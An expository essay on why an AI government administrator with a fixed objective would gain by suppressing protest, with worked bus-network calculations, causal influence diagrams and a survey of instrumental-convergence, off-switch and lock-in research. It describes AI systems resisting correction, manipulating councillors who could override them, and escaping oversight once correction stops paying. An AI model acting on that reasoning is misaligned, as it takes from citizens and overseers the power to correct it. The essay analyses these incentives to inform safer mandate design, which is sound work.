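# Why an AI administrator with a fixed objective would suppress protest, and which features of the objective would weaken the incentive

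## Fixed objectives, protest and instrumental goals

An AI administrator is an AI system that makes or carries out government decisions, such as granting or refusing permits, assigning patrols, scheduling buses and paying benefits. Its mandate is the statute or design document that sets its objective. When people protest against a decision, a human official may conclude that the policy has failed, or that its purpose was wrong from the start. An AI administrator whose objective cannot be revised can reach only the first conclusion. An argument from AI safety research suggests that such a system would have a reason to keep protest small.

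Existing systems fall well short of this description. In September 2025 Albania's parliament approved a cabinet that included Diella, a chatbot promoted to "minister" to clean up public procurement. A year later the project was still in development, and officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Under a larger plan of April 2026, the United Arab Emirates is to move half of its government's sectors and services within two years to agentic AI (software that carries out chains of tasks by itself) for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The project's slogan is more modest: "Human leads, AI enables", as Huda Al Hashimi put it in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic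 AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

The legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that AI systems already govern, since they rank speech, filter applicants and triage claims. That is a looser sense of governing than the one meant here. Full AI administrators and their mandates are still mostly at the planning stage.

### From mandate to score

Statutes use words such as "efficient" and "safe", but a system that optimises needs a number. The number by which an objective measures success is its score. The Emirati programme has begun to turn words into numbers. Its announcement promised a government "faster, more responsive, and more impactful". According to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*, the strategy that the Cabinet has since approved aims to cut the time that government operations take by at least 50 per cent and to improve the quality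 and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. These are targets for a whole programme, not the objective of any one machine, but they make "faster" a quantity. "Responsive" will become one only if somebody decides how to count it.

An administrator that maximises its expected score takes each available action, multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | *a*) × S(*o*), where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and S(*o*) is that outcome's score.

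Suppose a driver cares only about travel time. The motorway takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, when there is a crash, so its expected time is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes. The back road always takes 30 minutes, so the driver takes the motorway. If the radio then reports ice and the chance of a crash rises to one half, the expected time on the motorway becomes 40 minutes and the driver takes the back road.

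Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this scheme the standard model of AI. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces it from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and assume the end, through Antoine Arnauld's 1662 proposal to maximise expected value, to the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. Control theory, operations research and economics rest on versions of the model. Russell accepts it as an account of human rationality, because people are entitled to pursue their own objectives. He objects to applying it to machines, because they have no such entitlement and because we are very unlikely to specify our objectives for them completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as chess.

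### What makes an objective fixed

An objective is fixed when the administrator is certain it is correct, so nothing the administrator observes can change what it aims at. The driver in the example was unsure about crashes and learned something from the radio, but no broadcast could have taught her that minutes were the wrong thing to care about and that she should have stopped to visit her mother. A human driver would eventually work that out, but a machine with a fixed objective has no step in its calculation at which it could.

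An AI system can learn a great deal while its objective stays fixed. The Emirati announcement describes AI that will "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time", and a system could do so continuously without any change to the target set by its mandate. According to Russell, AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that their systems could not have definite knowledge of the world or of the effects of actions, but they mostly failed to notice that the objective must be uncertain too.

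Writing several weighted aims into the mandate does not solve the problem. Russell and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) both explain that if the system can never learn more about which aim is right, its uncertainty averages into a single definite objective. Suppose that a city's transport administrator gives a 60 per cent probability to the proposition that residents want short journeys and 40 per cent to the proposition that they want every neighbourhood served. Dropping a night bus stop outside a hospital scores +10 on journey time and −8 on access. The average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = +2.8, so the administrator drops the stop. It behaves exactly as if it had a fixed objective made of six parts speed and four parts access.

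The situation changes if the system can receive and use evidence about the right aim. Suppose the weights move to 30 and 70 per cent after residents object. The same calculation gives 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6, so the stop stays. An administrator built to expect such evidence can also gain by waiting for it before acting.

Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* (2019) builds on this difference. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, but it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The formal version is an assistance game, in which the machine must maximise a payoff that the person knows and it does not. The machine begins with a probability distribution over what the person might want and updates it as the two interact. An objection to the lost bus stop is then evidence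 about what the machine should be maximising, whereas a machine with a fixed objective can use it only as evidence about traffic, turnout or the mood of the council.

Russell lists as an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person, as they would in most political disputes. Residents who want the hospital stop and residents who want to get home sooner supply conflicting evidence. People show the same flexibility in smaller matters without any theory. Russell remarks in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* that someone who asks another person to fetch the coffee does not mean that it must arrive at all costs.

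### What a protest does

For an administrator, it is useful to define protest by its effects, as collective public action that disrupts ordinary activity, shows onlookers what the participants think, and presses for a change of policy or rule. A march past the transport office may do a little of each, while a strike mostly disrupts activity and a silent vigil mostly shows what its participants think.

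*The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025), a paper in economic theory, groups mass protest with bank runs and currency attacks, because in each case the authority has to give way if enough people act together against the status quo. A government may strengthen its security forces and tighten laws in advance to deter protesters. This can backfire, because citizens who see a heavy police presence may infer that the leader fears collapse and become bolder.

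*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) surveys research on how people learn by watching one another, including the informing effect of protest. Timur Kuran's 1987 model separates the preferences people hold in private from those they declare in public. Anyone who governs by survey or complaint form can therefore miss private discontent. The first people to protest show everyone else how widespread the dissatisfaction is and how severely the government punishes protest. Susanne Lohmann applied a model of this kind to the Leipzig protests of 1989 to 1991 in East Germany. In her model, each citizen's loss grows with the square of the distance between the government's policy and the one that citizen prefers. Using evidence from five cycles of protest, she argued that an information cascade, in which each turnout shapes the next, helps to explain the fall of the communist regime.

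The same dynamic works in reverse. When people expect a large protest and turnout falls modestly short, the movement can collapse quickly. An administrator with an interest in the outcome would therefore not need to stop everyone from attending, because reducing turnout somewhat might be enough.

A protest can convey two kinds of information. Information about means is evidence that a policy is failing by the objective's own measure, while information about ends is evidence that the objective itself is wrong. In the hospital stop example, a marcher might report on a placard that the new bus route sits in traffic every night. The administrator would learn something about journey times, so its fixed objective gives it good reason to take note. Another marcher might argue that a city should carry patients to hospital even when everyone else rides longer. If the objective measures only journey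 times, this message would not change the administrator's next decision, even if the administrator recorded it accurately.

Some protests are about who chose the aim, rather than the aim itself or the route to it. Abiri distinguishes alignment, which is whether a system optimises for the right objectives, from legitimacy, which is what gives anybody the right to set and enforce them. On his account, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. For a fixed-objective administrator, this sort of protest is like information about ends, because only a change to the mandate could address it.

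### Instrumental goals and the claim about protest

An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps to reach another goal. Money is the usual human example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the application to machines to Stephen Omohundro, who pointed out in 2008 that a robot with no built-in wish to survive would still avoid being switched off if that prevented it from completing its task. Russell put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), where he added that a robot uncertain about its objective would not behave this way. How general the argument is remains in dispute, but its core requires only that a machine has a task, can be stopped, and compares what would happen if it were stopped with what would happen if it continued.

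A robot scored only on fetching coffee fails if it is switched off, and it fails just as completely if the order changes to tea, however pleased the customer is. Amending an AI administrator's mandate has the same effect as changing the robot's order, and protest is one of the ordinary ways citizens get mandates amended. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to defend against any possible attempt to interfere with it, which covers this case in outline. His formal work with Hadfield-Menell, however, concerns one person and one switch. The result extends to a crowd, a legislature and a rule that might or might not change only where protest affects the score and the administrator has some means of affecting protest.

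Suppression is any act by the administrator that makes protest rarer, smaller, less visible or less effective. Toleration is leaving a protest to run its course and have its political effect. The claim under examination is that **an administrator that maximises the expected value of a fixed score has an incentive to suppress a protest whenever tolerating it would lower that value more than suppressing it would.** Information about means counts in favour of toleration because it helps the administrator score better later, but information about ends does not.

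"Incentive" here means the difference between two expected scores, such as the score for tolerating a march and the score for refusing its permit. It does not imply anger, fear or love of power. WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) translates a speech to the Albanian parliament in which the avatar Diella said it had no ambitions or personal interests. Even if that were strictly true of some future administrator, its incentive to refuse the permit would be the same, because ambition is not part of the comparison.

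An incentive to suppress protest does not guarantee that the administrator will do so. It may lack the authority, a rule may forbid suppression, or suppression may set back its objective more than it advances it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies might lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces human labour, raises the more familiar concern that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict and shut down unrest before it put meaningful pressure on anyone. That concern is about what a government would be capable of, whatever its leaders' reasons. The argument from fixed objectives identifies a reason for an AI administrator to suppress protest even if no leader wanted it suppressed.

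### How long a mandate might stay fixed

If legislators could easily correct a bad mandate, the incentive to suppress protest would matter less. In the near term, obstacles to correction include a crowded legislative calendar or a long contract with a supplier. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider a much longer term. They assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and argue that it would make extremely stable institutions feasible. Such an institution could preserve a detailed specification of its goals without loss and pursue them competently until something outside stopped it or the goals themselves required it to stop. With the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, it might last for millions of years. They consider a feature of the future locked in once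 its range of plausible outcomes has shrunk sharply.

A city transport mandate could do harm without measures on this scale, but the methods for keeping an AI system's goals from drifting are relevant at any scale. An institution could reset its AI systems to earlier versions, or have copies with less exposure to the world supervise copies with more. If an argument kept destabilising the systems, the institution could train weaker ones to recognise that argument and avoid all further contact with it. Finnveden and colleagues include philosophical arguments as well as facts. The same filter could naturally extend to a protester's case against the mandate.

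They also observe that many past rebellions succeeded because soldiers or security forces joined in or stood aside, and that this can no longer happen once aligned AI systems do those people's work. In a footnote that comes close to the problem of protest, they imagine an institution that values keeping its power, obeying a population, and not interfering with that population's beliefs. If the population comes to want the institution replaced, the institution has to give up one of the three. An administrator with a single fixed score doesn't face this dilemma, because the score determines which consideration gives way.

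They argue that this is feasible but say they are not predicting it. They are less confident about keeping AI systems faithful to a goal over long periods than about storing the goal, and they allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. They also think some stability could be good, for instance in an institution that resists every source of change except a few endorsed ones such as democratic voting. That model may attract a drafter because it protects the mandate from tampering and leaves it open to the electorate, but it also makes the vote the only thing that can end the administrator's current objective, and protest is one way people try to influence votes.

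## Finding where protest enters the score and whether suppression pays

A reviewer who has the administrator's mandate and a list of its powers can work out much of how it would treat protest. The reviewer first draws a diagram of what affects what, to see whether protest lies between the administrator's acts and its score. The reviewer then identifies the routes by which protest reaches the score, compares the expected scores under toleration and suppression, and finally adds the value of whatever the administrator could learn by letting the protest go ahead.

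### Drawing what affects what

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are boxes joined by arrows. One box represents the system's decision, another its score, and the rest whatever else matters in the situation. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. An arrow into the decision box marks something the system knows when it decides.

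Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns its score from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system may raise its score by changing those opinions. For instance, a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would favour posts that stir up strong feeling even though nobody gave the system that aim.

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. E[U] is the expected score of an optimal policy, and E[U(X_d)] is the expected score if some other decision *d* affected the score only through the variable X. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on X. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the score.

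Their paper does not consider protest, but the theorem holds for any variable, so the reviewer can put protest in the place of X and ask whether the administrator's acts can change protest and whether protest can change the score. If no such path exists, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If a path exists, some numbers would create it, and the reviewer has to find out whether the real ones do. The diagram cannot measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and its conclusions depend on the arrows being correct. For example, a reviewer who forgets that protest can lead to repeal will pass a mandate that ought to fail.

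The administrator's powers matter as much as its objective. Suppose a system only forecasts traffic and is scored on accuracy. It would score higher in a city without marches, but its forecasts do nothing to prevent them. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, marches have value of control for this system, meaning that it would gain from setting them if it could, but it has no control incentive. If it were given authority over road closures, it would acquire a control incentive even though its objective hadn't changed. Reviewers therefore need to redraw the diagram whenever an administrator gains a power.

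They also need to know how long a period the score covers. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training systems to optimise one step at a time, applies the theorem to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising reward. An ordinary agent of this kind has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while an agent that optimises one step at a time has one only over the immediate state and rewards. Repeal usually comes months after a march, so there may be no arrow from repeal to a score that closes at the end of each week.

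Almost every government decision affects protest, because people protest against decisions. Improving bus services, for example, is a legitimate way to shrink marches and raise the score. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable*, an analysis of why AI systems might try to manage the people who can override them, that the path test cannot separate such honest influence from manipulation. He proposes cutting the path that runs through the system's actual conduct and asking whether the system would still gain by changing what people observe. For protest, the question is whether the administrator would gain from a smaller march if the bus service stayed the same. If it would, and it has some way to shrink the march, the reviewer has found a possible reason for suppression.

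A diagram without such a path does not guarantee that the administrator will tolerate protest, because Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from their definition. For example, an administrator with no interest in who gathers in the main square could dig it up for drainage works and leave a movement without a place to meet.

### Four routes from protest to the score

Protest can lower the score directly by disrupting something the score measures. If a march closes a bridge and delays buses, a score based on journey times falls the same afternoon. The drop is usually small and temporary, and a human traffic manager would also count it as a loss.

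The amendment route is harder to see because the score need not change on the day of the protest. Protest makes repeal of the policy or a change to the mandate more likely, and the expected score falls in proportion. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), an economic model of a regime facing activists, has the same structure. The regime values the status quo at 1 and the aftermath of a successful protest at 0, and it chooses whether to concede, repress openly or repress in secret. An administrator whose policy scores well, and whose score would collapse if the policy were repealed, faces a similar pair of values, though its mandate sets them.

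*Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes Lohmann's model of the Leipzig protests, in which even a small protest can grow explosively if it is larger than people expected. The chance of repeal could therefore jump after a modest march, so an administrator that looked ahead would have more to gain from acting before the march than after it.

Protest can also reduce the public's cooperation with an administrator. Services depend on people to ride buses, pay fares and report faults. Dublin's bus network redesign, BusConnects, "requires significant buy-in from passengers", according to The Irish Times' *You're never going to keep everybody happy* (2025). In RTÉ's *Three BusConnects routes changing from today after protests*, a residents' representative in Finglas, in north Dublin, described nursing-home visitors arriving by taxi and parents driving their children to school after new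 routes began in October 2025.

Those residents were reacting to the bus routes, so an accurate diagram has an arrow from the routes to the extra cars that bypasses protest. Protest adds to the extra cars only where it spreads the refusal, as an organised boycott would. Suppression may not bring people back and may drive more of them away, so lost cooperation can be a reason to tolerate protest as well as to suppress it.

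The fourth route arises when the mandate itself counts complaints or unrest as failure. China offers a well-documented case involving human officials. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien 2012) uses interviews and archival sources to study people who travelled to the capital between 2003 and 2006 to complain about local authorities. From late 2004, a central committee issued monthly circulars that ranked every province by the number of "non-normal" petitioners registered at a holding centre in Beijing. Non-normal petitioning included handing out leaflets in Tiananmen Square and pretending to storm government gates. Provinces ranked their prefectures in turn, and directives in 2006 threatened county leaders with penalties ranging from lost bonuses to prosecution.

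Local officials responded by bringing petitioners home, coercing some of them, and bribing staff at the national petition bureau to delete registrations. Some officials did settle grievances, often by offering modest compensation on condition that the petitioning stopped. One county party secretary in Hebei made a village official read out his resignation in front of the farmers who had complained about embezzlement. But the ranking counted registrations, so deleting one could help a county as much as resolving the case behind it.

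The parallel with an AI administrator has limits. County leaders feared for their careers, the police in Beijing were running their own campaign against disruptive petitioners, and some petitioners made demands that no county could meet. But the scoring problem still applies. When complaints themselves count as failures, an administrator gains by removing a complaint, whether or not its cause is fixed.

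### Three mandates

The three mandates below are invented. The first is for a transport administrator, the second for one that decides benefit claims, and the third for one that assigns patrols and issues march permits.

| Mandate | Power over protest | Disruption | Amendment | Lost cooperation | Counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimise average travel time in the city over the next five years" | Closes roads for marches, or declines to | Yes, through blocked streets | Yes, because repeal brings back slower routes | Yes, if a boycott puts people in cars | No |
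| "Decide each claim correctly under the rules in force that day" | Very little | Only if a sit-in stops the work | Hardly any, because new rules become the new standard | Only if claimants withhold documents | No |
| "Reduce recorded complaints and public-order incidents each year" | Patrols and permits | Yes, if the march leads to incidents | Weak, if each year's score stands alone | Reversed, because people who stop reporting improve the score | Yes |

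The benefits mandate gives the administrator the least reason to suppress protest, because it scores decisions against the rules "in force that day". If protesters persuade the legislature to change who qualifies, the administrator applies the new rules and scores as well as before. It still has a small incentive to prevent such changes, since the new rules might be harder to apply accurately. Refusing an organiser's claim to punish her would lower its score if she qualifies.

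Unlike the public-order mandate, the transport mandate mentions neither protest nor complaint. But its five-year horizon gives it a strong amendment route, and the power to decide on road closures gives the administrator the means to act. The public-order mandate's score improves when residents lose faith in the authorities and stop reporting anything, so the administrator could score well even if residents had given up on it.

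### Comparing the expected scores

Suppose the transport administrator has introduced a new bus network, worth 100 points in travel time saved over the five years, and residents of several districts apply to march against it. If the administrator tolerates the protest, blocked streets subtract 4 points from its score, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the council will repeal the network, which would reduce the network's value to zero. If the administrator suppresses the protest, the effort subtracts 3 points, the remaining disruption subtracts 1, and the chance of repeal falls to 5 per cent. The figures are made up, but an administrator of this kind would perform this calculation.

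| | Tolerate | Suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the network | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of suppression | 0 | −3 |
| Disruption | −4 | −1 |
| Expected loss from repeal | −20 | −5 |
| **Expected score** | **76** | **91** |

Suppression scores 15 points higher than toleration. In general, it scores higher when (*r*ₜ − *r*ₛ) × V + (*D*ₜ − *D*ₛ) > *c*, where *r* is the chance of repeal and *D* the disruption under toleration (*t*) or suppression (*s*), V is the value of the policy, and *c* is the number of points lost by suppressing. Here the left side is 0.15 × 100 + 3 = 18, so suppression would score higher until *c* reached 18.

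Suppression saves 3 points in disruption but takes 3 points off the score itself, so its entire advantage comes from the amendment route. A drafter who considered only disruption would miss that advantage. The ranking in this example therefore depends on whether suppression really makes repeal less likely. If a ban caused an outcry and raised the chance of repeal to 25 per cent, suppression would score 71 and toleration would score higher.

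Clark includes this possibility in a formula for the net gain from any attempt to reduce the chance of an override:

R = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d′* − *d*)

*q* is the probability that the attempt works, Δ is the expected loss it removes if it does, and *c* is its net cost. *p* is the probability that the attempt provokes an override that would not otherwise have happened. *d* is the expected loss from override if the system does nothing, and *d′* is the loss from a provoked override. In the bus example, *d* is 20, Δ is 15, *d′* is 100, and *c* is zero if the disruption figures don't change. If suppression either works or provokes certain repeal, R is 15(1 − *p*) − 80*p*, which is negative once *p* passes about 16 per cent.

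Lost cooperation, which the base figures leave out, can also reverse the ranking. If residents who could not march gave up on the buses, and the network lost a fifth of its value, suppression would score 0.95 × 80 − 4 = 72, which is less than 76. Clark makes a related point about AI systems in general. They depend on people for power, hardware and maintenance, and people with less information, fewer options and less ability to coordinate may supply less of these. He notes that this dependence falls as systems become more capable. Similarly, in a city where nobody had an alternative to the bus, residents would have to keep riding, so suppression would not lower the administrator's score in this way.

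### What a march could teach the administrator

The calculations so far count protest only as a loss, but protest can also reveal problems that the administrator would improve its score by fixing. In Dublin, Route 80 replaced an older bus service through the village of Chapelizod. The new route crossed congested streets without bus lanes, and residents reported cancellations and waits of up to an hour and a half, according to The Irish Times' *Changes announced to contentious BusConnects route but further protests loom* (2025). On the evening before a planned protest, the National Transport Authority, which is responsible for the redesign, said the route had had a "rocky start" and promised to amend it. In February 2026 it moved three routes to a faster corridor along the river quays and said it expected fewer cancellations and better journey times, RTÉ reported. People made these decisions,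 but an administrator with a fixed travel-time objective would have had the same reason to move the buses.

It is hard to say how much the protests revealed. The authority said that it always monitors new services and fixes problems, so it may have known about the congestion already, and the marches may only have hurried the repair. Faults can also surface without protest. *Dublin revises transport plan after record number of public submissions* (Carey, 2019) reports that in 2019 the authority revised an earlier plan after 50,000 written submissions, cutting the share of passengers who would lose a direct route from as much as 15 per cent to 5 per cent. The Irish Times also reported a senior official at the authority as saying that the later protests did not reflect the general reaction to the new routes. An administrator would be right to allow for the fact that marchers are a self-selected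 sample.

In the running example, suppose the protest has a probability *p* of revealing a routing fault that the administrator would otherwise never find, and that fixing the fault would add 30 points. Toleration now has an expected score of 76 + 30*p*, while suppression still scores 91. Toleration scores higher only if 30*p* is greater than 15, so *p* must exceed 50 per cent.

The 50 per cent figure does not account for interactions between the terms. If the council repeals the network, the repair is lost with it. Toleration leaves a 20 per cent chance of repeal, so the repair is worth only 24 points in expectation and the break-even probability rises to 62.5 per cent. But repairing the fault might placate the residents. If that halved the chance of repeal to 10 per cent, the score under toleration when a fault is discovered would be 0.9 × 130 − 4 = 113, and the break-even probability would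 fall to about 41 per cent.

Other sources of information change the answer more, because the protest's value to the administrator depends on how much it raises the chance of finding the fault. If complaint forms and delay records would reveal the fault 30 per cent of the time anyway, the protest has to raise that chance above 80 per cent for toleration to score better than suppression. If they would reveal it at least half the time, no protest could be informative enough. Improving a city's complaint system may therefore remove the administrator's best reason to tolerate protest.

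All of this concerns information about means. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the routing fault has value of information, because knowing about it before deciding would raise the best score the administrator could reach. Whether travel time is the right goal for the city has no such value, since no arrow leads from the answer to the score except through repeal. Some of the Dublin protesters' demands were partly of this second kind. Chapelizod residents wanted their old direct service back, but they also objected that the authority had not consulted bus users before imposing its changes, and shorter journey times would not answer that objection.

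A protest can convey two kinds of information, and a fixed objective therefore makes only one of them useless to the administrator, which is evidence that its aim is wrong. That evidence also becomes harmful to the objective, because a marcher who convinces the public that the aim is wrong makes repeal more likely.

### When correction counts for nothing

Clark describes the amendment route for any system whose goal humans have the power to modify or end, though he does not discuss protest. Let X* be how far the system could expect to achieve its goal if nobody ever overrode it. When people can override it, it can expect only X* − *d*. The discount *d* is *v* × L, where *v* is the probability of an override and L is the expected loss when one occurs, so expected attainment falls as people become more willing to use their power. In the bus example, the discount is 0.2 × 100 = 20 under toleration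 and 5 under suppression.

He divides the power to override into capacity (whether the mechanism exists and works) and propensity (how likely people are to use it). Refusing a march permit does not change the council's legal capacity to repeal the network, but it lowers the council's propensity to do so. A reviewer who checks only that the council keeps its power of repeal would find nothing wrong.

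The result holds only if other things stay fixed, including how severe an override is, and councils can do more than repeal. Suppose the council can easily order a single stop restored, which lowers the administrator's score by 10 points, and protest makes it 50 per cent likely to do so instead of 20 per cent likely to scrap the network. Overrides become more frequent, but the discount falls from 20 to 5 points. This weakens the administrator's reason to keep people off the streets, so frequent small corrections may be safer than a rare drastic one.

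The discount is also positive only for an agent that Clark calls settled, meaning one that sees no corrective value in human intervention, either as information or as a way to catch its mistakes. This condition is stricter than having a fixed objective, because an agent can be certain of its aim and still expect to make errors in pursuing it. If it expects its overseers to catch enough of those errors, it will favor oversight. Clark gives the example of an agent that is certain it errs at some fixed rate and that oversight catches a share of the errors. Nothing it observes changes its mind, but it still gains from being overseen.

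An administrator that sees some value in correction may still suppress protest. In the bus example, an administrator that puts the chance of learning about the routing fault at 30 per cent credits the protest with 9 points of corrective value. But tolerating the protest would lose it 15 points, so it refuses the permit. Clark reaches the equivalent conclusion in his model, where an agent is deterred from escaping correction only if it values correction about as much as it gains by escaping.

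Clark calls the discount result nearly analytic once its conditions hold. It gives the direction of the incentive but not its size. His paper is a single-author manuscript that he revised through 45 rounds of criticism by AI models, which he says is not peer review. The discount claim is simple enough to check by hand and depends little on the more elaborate parts of the paper.

Clark argues that a goal of human welfare rules out destroying the people it is meant to benefit, but not manipulating the few who can override the administrator. To rule that out, the goal would also have to include people's informed control as an end in itself, or count unaccountable rule as a harm to everyone governed. He accepts that manipulating a large share of the population would set back a welfare goal much more than manipulating a handful of officials, provided that the goal counts manipulation as a harm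 at all. An administrator with such a goal might therefore leave protesters alone and manipulate councillors instead.

Clark tested whether eight leading models from different developers would notice the incentive. He gave each one only the premises (a settled objective, a goal that takes time, a standing human power of override and no credit for correction) and asked what followed. Of 79 answers, 76 derived the discount, and 60 went on to say that the agent had a reason to reduce the chance or the impact of intervention. Six of the eight models reached this full conclusion in most of their answers. In an earlier pilot, three of the eight had stopped short of the full conclusion because the premises described the override as outside the agent's control, so they in effect found that the agent's actions could not affect the override.

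The test was small, a single AI model scored the answers, and a model that reasons correctly about a hypothetical agent may not act like one. Still, a drafter should not count on an administrator failing to work out that protest could lower its score.

A drafter also cannot count on the value of correction to last. Clark describes it as a wasting asset that falls in value as the agent becomes more competent, and notes that an agent planning over several rounds could collect corrections early and escape oversight later. A transport administrator could do this without any plan to deceive. In the first months of a new network, faults are common and a march has a good chance of exposing one, so permits are worth granting. Once the routes run smoothly, that chance drops towards zero and the comparison returns to 76 against 91. Those still marching by then will probably be people who object to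 the network's purpose, and the administrator has nothing to learn from them.

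## How far instrumental convergence supports the prediction

The bus example uses one network, one council and invented figures, but the thesis of instrumental convergence suggests that its result may apply more widely. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that we can expect an agent to pursue them even if we don't know its final goal. If so, many objectives other than travel time would also create an incentive to suppress protest, and a drafter might not remove it by choosing a different one. The thesis doesn't show how large the incentive is, because it gives no estimate of how much a march raises the chance of repeal or how many points the administrator loses by refusing a permit.

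Omohundro's 2008 point about the robot and its off switch is one of several such predictions. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expect an intelligent agent to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it desires. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes Bostrom's 2012 version as a leading statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom claims that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

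Bostrom also argues that even an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". Campaigners who want an administrator's mandate amended threaten its goal system in this sense. Bostrom had superintelligence in mind, meaning a system far more capable than any human, and such an agent might eliminate threats by killing people. Refusing a march permit is a much milder way of removing a threat, and an administrator could see the advantage with only the arithmetic of the bus example.

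In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two existing accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the alarming conclusion. The designers of an administrator with a score have already settled this question by making it choose the act with the highest expected score, whether or not philosophers would agree that the act promotes its goal.

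### Counting the goals that favour staying in charge

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced "a wide range of final goals" with assignments of rewards that they could count. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. As Thorstad explains the method, they take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states, and count how many shuffles favour each choice. If one choice leads to a region that contains a copy of everything available in another region, at least as many shuffles favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. Models often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

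For example, an administrator might either accept replacement, which leads to one outcome, or stay in post and choose among three bus networks. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and replacement comes first in 6 of them. In the other 18, one of the networks comes first, so the administrator does best by staying. With nine networks, staying would be best in nine rankings out of ten. Turner and colleagues do not discuss protest, but if a march might lead to replacement, the same count implies that most objectives would favour stopping the march from succeeding, provided that stopping it had no downside.

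Clark points out that the result covers most reward functions but not all, and that it concerns optimal policies. Alexander Turner, the lead author, has argued that trained systems do not generally optimise the reward used to train them. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis to goals that an agent learns in training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark considers it an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

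Thorstad objects to this method of counting. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same method, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Either this prediction is good and designers have an easy fix for the danger, or it is bad and the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

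He also argues that we learn little about a particular agent by shuffling its values. If someone values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, it is not merely luck that he doesn't have the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime.

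These are good objections to using the count as a forecast about unknown agents. They do not affect the bus example, where the objective is written down and dividing repeal into a hundred separate states would leave the expected loss at 20 points. The theorem adds little support there, because nobody has to guess the administrator's values. It is more useful where training may have given a system goals that differ from its mandate in ways nobody has identified. Drafters also don't pick objectives at random, and the benefits mandate shows that they can choose one that creates almost no incentive to suppress protest.

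### Random desires and the bus example

Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, we could predict nothing, because random desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. In more complicated choices, he finds that the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. In the bus example, only the bias towards preserving desires favours suppression at all clearly, though the other two seem to at first.

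Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the only outcomes are that the network survives or is repealed, toleration scores √(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.82, and suppression scores √(0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.95, so suppression leaves less to chance. But if a ban caused an outcry that raised the chance of repeal to 25 per cent, suppression would score only 0.79, and toleration would leave less to chance. The bias toward acts that leave less to chance also appears only when the agent has three or more options, for instance if the administrator could move the march as well as allow or refuse it.

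The bias towards preserving desires fits the amendment route best. Suppose that the council will amend the mandate unless the administrator intervenes, and that the administrator would choose network *a* under the new mandate but could choose *a* or *b* under its present one. Gallow allows that an agent may also care whether its desires change, so getting *a* under the new mandate is a different outcome from getting *a* under the present one. Two of the three possible outcomes therefore require keeping the mandate. If their values are independent draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that keeping the mandate is the better choice is two-thirds. Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half in this decision, and he expects the same mechanism to operate in many others.

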